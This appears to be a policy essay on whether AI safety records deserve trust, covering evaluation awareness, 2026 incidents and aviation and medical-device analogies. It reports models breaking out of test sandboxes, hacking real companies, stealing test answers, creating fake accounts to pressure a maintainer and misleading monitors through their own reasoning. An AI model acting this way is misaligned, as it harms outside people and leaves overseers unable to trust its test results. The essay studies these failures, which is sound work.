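- If a misaligned model passes 1% of the time, 5 of the 500 pass. The chance that a model with a clean result is misaligned is 5 in 9,030, or about 0.06%.
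- If a misaligned model passes 90% of the time, 450 pass. The chance is now 450 in 9,475, or about 4.7%, barely below the 5% that the developer started with.

This is an application of Bayes' theorem:

$$P(M \mid C) = \frac{P(M) \times P(C \mid M)}{P(M) \times P(C \mid M) + P(A) \times P(C \mid A)}$$

*M* means the model is misaligned, *A* means it is aligned, and *C* means its test result is clean. The vertical bar means "given", so *P*(*C* | *M*) is the chance that a misaligned model tests clean. A clean record is valuable only if that chance is low.

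More tests of the same kind may not help. Suppose 100 of the 500 misaligned models can recognise the test and always pass, while the other 400 pass 1% of the time. After one test, 104 misaligned models remain among the 9,129 that passed, or about 1.1%. A second test would catch nearly all of the 4 that passed by chance, but none of the 100 that recognise the test. The statistical bounds for systems that do not adapt cannot account for those 100.

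The formula does not include the reason a misaligned model passes. The model may have recognised the test, or the test may have left out the situations in which it misbehaves.

Developers can estimate how often misaligned models pass an audit by deliberately training such models and auditing them. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes an exercise in which an automated auditor identified the problem in 7 out of 10 cases where researchers had instructed an older model to behave oddly. If misaligned models also passed 30% of the time, a clean result would lower a 5% estimated probability of misalignment to about 1.6%. Auditors also identified all three models that researchers had trained to undermine the company, but had not trained to hide it.

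In the most recent exercise, researchers trained a model to put flaws into code only in circumstances the audit did not recreate. The audit missed this behaviour, but the company's monitoring caught it. Like planted violations, these exercises may overstate how often auditors would catch a model that had developed its own way of hiding.

### How often do models notice a test?

AI models quite often suspect that they are being tested, and recent models do so more often. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected customers in April 2026, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that this happened most in the scenarios most relevant to loss of control, such as those about resisting shutdown.

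Noticing a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic now tries to measure this with an investigator that examines a model's internal activity and a judge that scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test appears connected to a concrete choice. The share of transcripts scoring that high was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company barely estimates whether that awareness makes Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. For example, a model that noticed a test and refused a harmful request might also have refused if it hadn't noticed.

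*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated security exercise that tested whether models would attack an outsider. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They left GPT-6 Astra out of their main comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. Opus 5.5 never attacked, but after reading its reasoning, the researchers thought that part of its improvement over earlier Anthropic models might come from noticing that someone could be evaluating its alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of better training or because they are aware of the test.

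METR (2026) had already raised this concern in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment results.

### Why a developer might trust the results anyway

A developer can reply that its model has limited ability to act covertly, as Anthropic partly did in its April case for Mythos Preview. A model with a consistent hidden aim would have to keep that aim out of everything it wrote, including its chain of thought, over a vast number of conversations. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it reasoned at length, while earlier models had almost never succeeded. When researchers gave recent models a password and told them never to reveal it, none could reliably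 keep it secret through a long conversation.

Anthropic drew only moderate confidence from these results. It thought a misaligned model was unlikely to do badly on purpose but could not rule this out. The results are also better evidence about elaborate plots than about simple ones. In a review of an earlier report, on Claude Opus 4, METR accepted that a model might be unable to hide complex reasoning but did not think this applied to simple reasoning about misaligned goals or about being tested. Recognising a test and behaving well in it may take very little thought, and Volkswagen's software did something similar with a few sensor readings.

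Interpretability, the study of a model's internal activity, offers a more direct check. Researchers at Anthropic found internal patterns in Mythos Preview associated with being tested, suppressed them and ran the behavioural tests again. The model became modestly more willing to go along with harmful instructions and misuse, but its rates of deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Test awareness therefore seems to have made this model's results look somewhat better, mostly on misuse. However, nobody had shown that suppressing those patterns would reliably expose a misaligned model that was behaving well because it had noticed the test. The researchers also did not use the method in their most realistic tests.

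Another option is to make tests more realistic. UK AISI built a tool that simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. Anthropic's auditors can now give a model working tools on an isolated computer, copies of the company's own code and the start of a real user's session. Anthropic has not measured how much difference this makes, and AISI's trouble with Astra shows that a newer model may detect a simulation that was realistic enough for an earlier one.

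Anthropic relied most on data from real use. Its staff used Mythos Preview for their own work under monitoring, and the company described this evidence as "inherently immune" to evaluation awareness. Real work does avoid most of the problem, as driving on real roads did for Volkswagen's cars. But Anthropic acknowledged that ordinary work contains few of the extreme situations in which a model might misbehave. "Immune" is also too strong, because Järviniemi and colleagues note that some models say they are in a simulation even when they are in real use. A model that mistakes real work for a test might behave unusually well, although models that made this mistake in several security tests in 2026 behaved unusually badly.

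### The incidents of 2026

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had escaped a sealed test environment. They broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test they were taking (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*). METR later investigated at OpenAI's offices. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of them took part in the attack.

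The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that turned up three incidents, and the company found a fourth in August. In each incident, Anthropic had given a model a hacking exercise against a fictional target and told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet accessible.

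| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's private information | Regarded the machine as part of the exercise, after trying and failing to abandon the task |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Took user data from a real company and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it had permission |
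| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside machines installed, and reached a security firm's database | Explained the signs away |
| Unreleased research model | Broke into an unrelated company's systems | Decided that the internet was a replica, then recognised a real company and stopped |

Anthropic believes that all 15 machines belonged to security firms that install new software in order to inspect it, which limited the damage.

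In July, during tests in which UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm. AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions across 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a Meta model also hacked a real company during a safety test.

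Some of these incidents went unnoticed for months. The earliest of the three that Anthropic disclosed in July dated from April, so it had gone undetected for about three months, as US congressman Greg Casar pointed out in a letter to the company. The fourth happened in January, but the company's first search missed it, so it stayed hidden for about seven months. Casar (2026) also wrote that a team at OpenAI had seen its models communicating without permission in late May, but nobody had escalated the warning.

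Anthropic already had transcripts showing the incidents, but none were known before July, partly because nobody had looked for them. Its staff began reviewing the transcripts on 23 July and had identified the first three incidents by the next day. The two affected organisations that the company had reached by the time of its disclosure had not noticed the intrusions either. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

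### What the models made of the evidence

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had said they believed the systems were simulated. In September, after several weeks of experiments, Anthropic withdrew that judgement and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

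In one experiment, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence the model had encountered during its run, one at a time, and asked whether it came from a real system or a simulated one. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such a sign in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The model could interpret the evidence correctly but rarely did so while it had a task to finish.

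The researchers also replayed the run with different evidence. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, it said the target might be real in about 11% of replays, and in 88% when the signs that it was real were stronger. It went ahead in about 45% of replays in both cases. When a message stated outright that the system was on the public internet, Mythos 5 dropped the original plan every time, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

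Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar gap between what models said and what they did. They replayed AISI's incident in a simulation, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. As they added evidence, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every replay. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would do real harm. However, when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models. Even so, a developer that tested these models by asking them about right and wrong would have concluded that they behaved much better than they did.

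Anthropic then built its own simulation and ran each model through it 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning treated something about the situation as fake, this time correctly.

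Evaluation awareness can push results in either direction. A model may behave better than it would in real use if it suspects it is being checked, or worse if it concludes that nobody can get hurt. Evaluators therefore have to find out what the model took the test to be, because marking every result down a little would not correct for both effects.

AISI's researchers advise against dismissing bad results from a model that knew it was in a simulation. The incidents are a good reason to follow this advice, since Mythos 5 gave the excuse that it was in a simulation even though the people and systems were real.

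Biased reasoning can mislead monitors too. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the activity as simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. When a monitor reads a model's own account of its actions, a clean record may partly reflect how convincing that account is.

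### A failed record without hidden aims

Before the incidents, Mythos 5 had a good record. In pre-release alignment tests, it scored about as well as Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview and ahead of every other earlier Claude model, although Anthropic noted that it sometimes acted recklessly to achieve a user's goal. The tests had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its limits. In terms of Bayes' theorem, a model with this fault was likely to test clean without faking good behaviour, because the tests did not cover the conditions that exposed the fault.

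The tests were also too imprecise to guide a decision about training. Anthropic made two versions of Mythos 5, and trained one of them on tasks that taught it to accept failure when it could succeed only by crossing a boundary. The version without this training scored slightly worse on alignment, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Staff found that version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now considers leaving those tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, it trained a version of the model on a wider set of them. That version's median score for biased reasoning was 2, compared with 4 for the released model, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 10 is worst.

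A model with a hidden aim would probably act to further that aim and hide what it had done. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between copies and no attempt at concealment. The early Opus 4.6 tried eight times to give up. When researchers replayed the unreleased model's run and allowed it to abandon a broken task, it did so every time within four turns of losing its target.

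Faulty training is a more ordinary explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that it could complete by cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, that model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the company's production models did so. A model that has learned to get a high score by any available means can do serious damage even if it has no other goal.

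This evidence does not rule out hidden aims in the models. In 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, interpretability tools gave weak signs that it registered the system as real, though these tools can produce false readings. The finding of no concealment also covers only Anthropic's four cases. In AISI's incident, Mythos 5 deceived an outsider with fake identities, and METR reportedly found that 7% of the transcripts it examined at OpenAI were spoofed.

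The difference between a gap in the tests and a hidden aim matters most because the two need different remedies. A developer can close a known gap by adding the missing situation, as Anthropic did when it added impossible hacking exercises to its pre-release tests. That would do little about a model that recognised the new exercise and behaved well until it was over. Catching such a model requires evidence that does not depend on fooling it, such as monitoring what it does in every setting. Anthropic now uses a monitor that stops a test when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet. Monitoring of Astra also covers training and testing, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

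## Does a safety record carry over to the next version?

By the time an AI model has built up a long safety record, its developer has usually replaced it. Anthropic's most capable model was Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Mythos Preview in April. By mid-July it was an internal model that the company calls Model 2. Much of the evidence a developer can offer that its newest model behaves well therefore comes from older models.

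Evidence from earlier models is only useful if the new model resembles them in the ways that matter for safety. Anthropic has argued that its new models do, but it gave the argument less weight in April, after an unusually large jump in capability. Regulators of aircraft and medical devices accept similar arguments, sometimes with bad results. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX as a change to a 1960s design, and new flight-control software then contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

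### The continuity argument

A continuity argument infers that a new model is probably safe because similar earlier models behaved well. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers Opus 4.6, uses one to set a low starting estimate of risk before it considers tests of the model itself. The argument concerns "coherent" misaligned goals, which a model would pursue across many different situations while trying to keep them hidden. It has five steps:

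1. People used the earlier models widely, sometimes for high-stakes work, while researchers inside and outside the company looked for problems.
2. If one of those models had been pursuing a dangerous goal, it could not have hidden every sign of it.
3. Nobody saw any significant signs.
4. Anthropic's way of training models therefore tends to produce models without such goals.
5. The new model is similar to its predecessor in training and capability, so it probably lacks them too.

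The argument depends most on the claim that earlier models could not have hidden a dangerous goal. Anthropic acknowledges that a model could be an exception if it decided it could not risk being caught and behaved well for many months after release. The company thinks earlier, clumsier failures would very likely give a warning before any model reached that point. That is plausible if the ability to hide goals develops gradually, but less so if it appears in one large jump.

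The claim that nobody saw any signs is only as reliable as the search for them. When Anthropic published the February report, it did not yet know about the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic gives separate reasons for trusting its training. It tries to avoid tasks that could reward a model for gaining power in the real world. To check this, Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 the training code and asked it to score each environment from 0 to 100 for how likely the environment was to encourage such behaviour. No environment scored above 18. The check failed to run on 4% of environments, as METR later learned, though staff looked at those and found nothing more worrying. One weakness is that the older model was grading its successor's training, so the scores would have been unreliable if Opus 4.5 had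 been misaligned.

The company has also trained misaligned models on purpose. Small changes to its normal training did not readily produce models with coherent or well-hidden goals. One model misbehaved inconsistently, and others admitted to lying when researchers pressed them. In one study, a model stopped confessing its goal only after intensive further training. This suggests that subtle misalignment is hard to produce by accident, at least in models like those tested, most of which were less capable than Opus 4.6.

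Anthropic's continuity argument applies only if a new model has a recent predecessor that was trained similarly, is not dramatically less capable, and was closely watched. Even then, tampering with the training data could make the new model behave very differently. In a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) had already set conditions for extending its findings to later models. Claude Opus 4.1 met them, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) likewise describes the findings as covering future models only within a specified scope.

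### How much of the record survives a change

A simple calculation shows why similarity matters so much. Let *b* be the chance that a newly trained model with no record is misaligned, and let *r* be the lower chance for an earlier model after a long clean record. Let *q* be the chance that something in the new model's training has made the old record irrelevant. The chance that the new model is misaligned is then

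$$(1-q)\,r + q\,b$$

Suppose the risk with no record, *b*, is 5%, and the earlier model's record has reduced its risk, *r*, to 0.1%. If there is a 10% chance that the record no longer applies, the new model's risk is about 0.6%. If the chance is 50%, its risk is about 2.6%, roughly half of *b*.

Collecting more evidence about the old model soon stops helping. Even if its record were perfect and *r* fell to zero, a 10% chance that the record is irrelevant to the new model would leave a risk of 0.5%. To get below that, the developer would have to show that the two models are more alike, or test the new one.

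### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic gave the continuity argument less weight in its April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, because the gap in capability between that model and Opus 4.6 was larger than the gaps between previous releases. It still considered the argument some evidence, since the parts of development most relevant to alignment had stayed similar. It was also less sure that its experiments with deliberately misaligned models applied to Mythos Preview, which was much more capable than the models tested.

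Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned release so far, but rated its risk higher than that of earlier models. The model was better at getting around restrictions and people were giving it more autonomous work, which together outweighed the improvement in its behaviour.

Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* called the continuity argument weak and noted that Anthropic had admitted this. The criticism is fair if the argument has to stand alone, but Anthropic also relied on tests, monitoring and checks of the training process. However, the company found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security while developing the model, and said the same rigour would not be enough for more capable models. A later model trained in a similar way can inherit the faults of that process as well as its strengths.

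The rating for misalignment changed in August, when Anthropic raised it from "very low" to "low".

| Report in 2026 | Most capable models covered | What Anthropic inferred from earlier models | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6 | Dangerous coherent goals are very unlikely, because the model is close to its predecessor | Very low but not negligible |
| April | Mythos Preview | Such goals are unlikely, but the argument deserves less weight than before | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
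| August | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is unlikely | Low |

The summary of the Mythos 5 system card, a document published with the model, had also briefly rated alignment risk "low". Anthropic corrected that to "very low" on 25 June to match the rest of the document, so the August rating was a real change.

Anthropic attributed the increase to the recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the commentator thezvi writes that the separate claims in the company's report implied a very low risk, but the company chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. The accounts are consistent, since the incidents were a reason to doubt both the models and the company's ability to notice problems.

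The August report gives continuity with earlier models as one of four reasons to think that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic says that experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment of the current ones each make it "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately misaligned models and the way Anthropic trained the current models each make it only "somewhat unlikely".

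Four moderately strong reasons can add up to a very strong one only if they would not all fail together, and these might. If the new models were good at hiding what they do, they could mislead the alignment assessment, and earlier models might have done the same. As thezvi notes, the report concedes that many of its other claims would fail if the models had strong covert abilities.

Anthropic also lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models get larger. Model 2 was not another jump as large as the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. But because its main task tests were saturated, Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2's abilities than in its assessments of earlier models, and it could not easily show that two models were close in capability.

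### What METR made of the argument

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) agreed that models trained in Anthropic's current way were relatively unlikely to have dangerous coherent goals, but did not agree that Opus 4.5's good behaviour provided strong assurance about Opus 4.6. METR concluded that the changes between the two models were plausibly too large, based on private information from Anthropic about scale and training and on its own measurements of the models' capabilities. It classed this disagreement as minor because it did not change the overall verdict of very low risk.

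Two other METR findings weaken the case for continuity. METR was unsure whether Opus 4.6 was incapable of hiding misaligned goals, partly because the evidence did not come from models trained to hide things as well as possible. It also thought that the known cases of misbehaviour, though not severe, were weak evidence that the model had some misaligned goals and that the tests might have missed others.

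METR put more trust in the new model's own record. It said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks gave direct evidence about Opus 4.6, whereas a much longer record for Opus 4.5 could give only indirect evidence. But a developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet have evidence from its public use.

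METR returned to the subject in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed the August report's case on misalignment. The reviewers call it relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. A reviewer who has only the developer's report must largely take the developer's word for how similar two models' training was. To check this, an auditor would need both models' training records.

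### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967. When Boeing developed the MAX in the 2010s, it applied to amend the existing certificate. In such cases, regulators concentrate on what has changed, and some unchanged parts can keep meeting older standards. Airlines also valued the similarity, because pilots of the previous version could switch to the MAX after a short computer course. A US House committee found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training.

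The MAX had larger engines, mounted higher and further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. If the sensor gave a false reading, the software could force the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and everyone on board both aircraft died.

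MCAS had itself changed during development. It was originally designed to act only at high speed and move the horizontal part of the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later allowed it to act at low speed and move the tail by 2.5 degrees, and dropped a second condition for switching it on. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as a complete function in its certification documents. Different groups at the FAA had received only fragments of information about it, so few people could see how powerful it had become.

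Boeing also assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a malfunction. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the many alarms that a failed sensor would set off. The House committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. The manual that airlines gave their pilots did not explain MCAS.

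The 737 had been in service for decades, but none of that experience was evidence about MCAS on the MAX. A similar problem could arise if a developer gave an AI model long-term memory or the ability to direct thousands of other agents. A good record from earlier models would be little evidence of how the new one would use that capability, and it might distract reviewers from the capability itself, which would need the most attention.

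Boeing had a reason to make MCAS look like a small change. According to the House committee, Boeing employees warned in notes from 2013 that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification and training work. An AI developer would have the same incentive if its duties were lighter for models that resembled earlier ones, so someone other than the developer should judge how similar a new model is.

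Since Congress changed the law in December 2020, manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a direct command from the pilot. The FAA must check the assumptions about how people will respond to a critical new design feature before it can leave the feature's review to the manufacturer. Congress also told the agency to re-examine how it approves changed aircraft, but did not abolish that process. Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once each time the nose rises too far.

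### Medical devices and chains of small changes

The MAX was one large change that looked small, but small changes can also add up over many versions. Most moderate-risk medical devices reach the US market under section 510(k) of the country's main drug and device law. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called a predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the manufacturer must show that the new device is at least as safe and effective. Manufacturers can often show equivalence without a clinical trial.

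The predicate may have reached the market by comparison with an even older device, so a chain of comparisons can go back to a device sold before 1976. Until then, manufacturers of most devices did not have to prove them safe.

Each comparison in the chain can be reasonable even if the whole chain is not. Suppose that the usual tests cannot detect a 5% increase in a device's failure rate, and that each new version is 5% worse than the last. After 20 versions, the failure rate has risen by a factor of

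$$1.05^{20} \approx 2.65$$

Comparing each version with its predecessor would never reveal the problem, but comparing the 20th version with the first probably would.

The ASR XL, an artificial hip from the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary DePuy, is a well-known failure of the system. DePuy obtained clearance for it without a clinical trial of the new combination of parts. The hip's metal ball moved inside a metal cup, and friction between them could release particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after British data showed that about 13% of patients needed another operation within five years. In 2013 the researchers Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced its clearance back through 95 earlier devices spanning more than 50 years. The FDA now requires a full approval application for hips of this kind.

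The 510(k) route has a reasonable defence, because a trial for every improved syringe or surgical clamp would delay useful products and teach doctors very little. Ralph Hall, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, estimated that fewer than 0.5% of the clearances he studied led to a recall in the FDA's most serious class. Critics cite a 2011 study in which 71% of the devices in such recalls had come through 510(k), but that share does not show that the route is more dangerous than full approval, because most devices the FDA reviews take it. Recalls are also an incomplete measure of safety, because a device can harm people for years before anybody notices.

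An expert committee of the US Institute of Medicine recommended in 2011 that the FDA replace the equivalence route, because showing that a device is equivalent to an older one does not show that it is safe. The FDA kept the route. Equivalence works well for mature products, such as syringes, whose failures doctors understand and can see. It works less well when designers combine familiar parts in a new way, and AI models are closer to that case.

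Anthropic's continuity argument relies heavily on comparison with a model's immediate predecessor, so it could have the same problem of gradual drift. The company can reduce this risk by running a fixed set of tests on every model and comparing the newest model with a much older one as well as with its predecessor. Some of the tests would have to stay secret and out of the training data, or later models might simply learn to pass them.

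### The EU's rule for similar AI models

The EU's Code of Practice applies a version of the equivalence rule to AI. For a given type of risk, a developer can compare its new model with a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have passed the Code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design, behaviour and safeguards to compare the two properly, and must have no other good reason to think the reference model's risk is unacceptable.

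The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets conditions on both capability and behaviour:

- The developer does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- Its scores on relevant capability benchmarks are no higher, apart from minor increases that add no material risk.
- No known difference in its design, capabilities, propensities, access to tools or safeguards is likely to increase the risk.

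The main benefit is that the developer does not have to arrange independent external evaluations for that risk, though it still has to assess the risk itself.

Under the benchmark condition, Mythos Preview could not plausibly have qualified for sabotage risk with Opus 4.6 as the reference, because it was much more capable, even though Anthropic considered it better aligned. The rule will mostly help developers of smaller or cheaper models, or of minor updates, and will rarely apply to a company's most capable new model.

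The Code shares two weaknesses with the 510(k) route. Models released before July 2025 can serve as references without having passed the full assessment, much like devices sold before 1976. The Code also disregards minor increases in capability, so a developer that moved to a newer reference model with each release could accumulate many such increases. The developer could avoid this by keeping the same reference model for several generations.

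The rule is also less strict about differences in propensity than about differences in capability. A developer must run capability benchmarks, but for propensity it only has to be unaware of any difference that would increase the risk. A developer that looked less hard would find fewer differences.

### When should a record count?

An old record is relevant if the new model would fail for the same reasons as the old one. Three days after publishing its April report, Anthropic clarified that some of its statements about risk, including in a section on future models, covered only alignment failures similar to those it had found in Mythos Preview. A developer could list each important change in training and ask what new kind of failure it might cause. For each of the most worrying changes, it could train two small models that differ only in that change and compare them.

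A regulator would also need to know how much models vary when the training process stays essentially the same. When Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, the difference in their alignment scores was within the normal variation between training runs. If repeated runs of the same process produce noticeably different behaviour, a clean record for one model is limited evidence even about another model trained the same way.

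For a safety record to carry over, the change in capability has to be small, especially in the abilities that would let a model hide misbehaviour. A higher chemistry score might not matter, but if the new model is much better at avoiding monitors, its predecessor's record is far less informative. The developer should set the permitted increase before it sees the test results. It should also test models trained to hide misbehaviour as well as possible, because METR expected that further training would have raised Opus 4.6's score on a test of secret sabotage. If the tests have saturated, the developer cannot show that the increase was small, and the old record should count for little.

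Finally, people have to use the new model in much the same way as the old one. METR wanted Anthropic to add such a condition to its February report, so that the finding of low risk would extend to later models only if no other major AI developer was using Claude on a large scale with possibly weaker safeguards. The same reasoning applied to Mythos Preview. Anthropic left external use out of its assessment because only a small group of customers had access, so a general release would have required a new assessment of the risks of external use, even if the model had not changed.

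A model may pass these tests for some failures and not for others. If a developer gives a model new tools without retraining it, its record on lying in conversation may still be useful, but its record on respecting access limits may not be. Regulators could let the developer carry over evidence about some failures and require new evidence about the rest. The developer should have to show that each part of the old record still applies, because retraining a model, like manipulating a weakened strain, can bring a danger back.

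## Should autonomy duties ease for a well-behaved model, and on what terms?

I think some of a model's extra duties should ease if its developer has good evidence of how that model behaves, none of it from an older model. Good behaviour affects how often a person needs to approve what the model does. The security duties should stay, because good behaviour doesn't stop a thief from copying the model's weights.

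Any easing should also stop at a fixed minimum, partly because a good record can hide a serious fault. In 2002, workers at an American nuclear plant with perfect ratings found that acid had eaten through almost the whole thickness of the reactor's steel cap.

### Three positions

The strictest position, which I'll call fixed duties, is that a duty should last as long as the capability that triggered it. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all give some weight to good behaviour, so none of them holds this position, and I constructed the AI version here. The best argument for it is that the duties exist in case the evidence is wrong. A model that behaves well only until it can do serious damage would also have a clean record. Keeping a duty on a safe model takes time and money, but removing it from a dangerous one could cause permanent harm.

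An article in Nuclear Plant Journal (2019) made a similar argument about reactors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was considering fewer routine inspections for plants that performed well, and the article objected that those inspections had always been meant as a minimum.

The opposite position is earned easing, in which duties loosen as a clean record grows. This is also a constructed position for AI. Its supporters could argue that the duties exist to reduce risk and that good behaviour is evidence of lower risk. They could add that developers would have less reason to collect evidence if it could never change the duties. Reviewers also have limited time, and checking a model that has behaved well for a year leaves less time for new or suspicious ones. NRC Commissioner Weaver argued in February 2026, in *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, that better performance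 by reactor operators justified less oversight.

A middle position is selective easing, which loosens some duties but not others. Google comes closest to this, since at its tracked level good behaviour can replace safeguards against misalignment but not security. Anthropic does not propose easing in this form, but its recommendations for automated research fit the same logic, since they list evidence of propensity only in the argument about the models themselves. The case for selective easing is that each duty has its own purpose, so a developer who wants a duty eased should have to show that its purpose has become less important.

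### What it costs to keep the duties

The clearest figure is that OpenAI's internal monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for staff time, or for the benefits people lose when a model reaches them late.

Delay is also hard to measure. Anthropic asks outside reviewers to comment on a risk report within 30 days but does not yet require them to finish before its board sees the report, so the review may cause no delay. Requiring a person to approve each of a model's important actions would slow all of them, which could remove most of the benefit of using a model that works much faster than people.

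Fixed duties may also weaken the incentive to invest in alignment. A developer that spends heavily on making its model trustworthy gets no regulatory benefit if it faces the same duties as one that doesn't. The spending may still pay off by attracting customers, who don't want a model that deletes their files. No one knows how much extra alignment research a promise of easing duties would produce, and developers would spend some of the money on making models look aligned.

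Anthropic's competitive argument is that a careful developer who slows down alone lets careless ones set the pace. This is a reason to worry about any burdensome duty, whether the model behaves well or badly, so it does not show that duties should ease when a model behaves well. It better supports putting the same duties on every developer.

Anthropic has committed to matching its competitors' overall level of protection, and to delaying its own models until it can, if it has strong evidence that every competitor at or near Anthropic's automated-research threshold can show that catastrophic risk is contained. If it instead goes ahead largely because other companies are creating similar risks anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from a research organisation, considers it better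 to be honest about such limits than to keep commitments the company would not follow. It also warns that other companies could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### What it costs to ease too soon

The worst cost is a catastrophe that the duty would have prevented. Nobody has a reliable figure for its probability, but a simple calculation shows how small that probability can be before the duty stops being worth its price. If a duty costs *C* a year and a catastrophe would cost *L*, the duty pays for itself when it reduces the yearly chance of catastrophe by at least

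$$p = \frac{C}{L}$$

For a duty that costs $50 million a year and a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion, *p* is 1 in 20,000. By the rule of three, it would take about 60,000 years without a catastrophe to show from the record alone that the yearly risk is below *p*.

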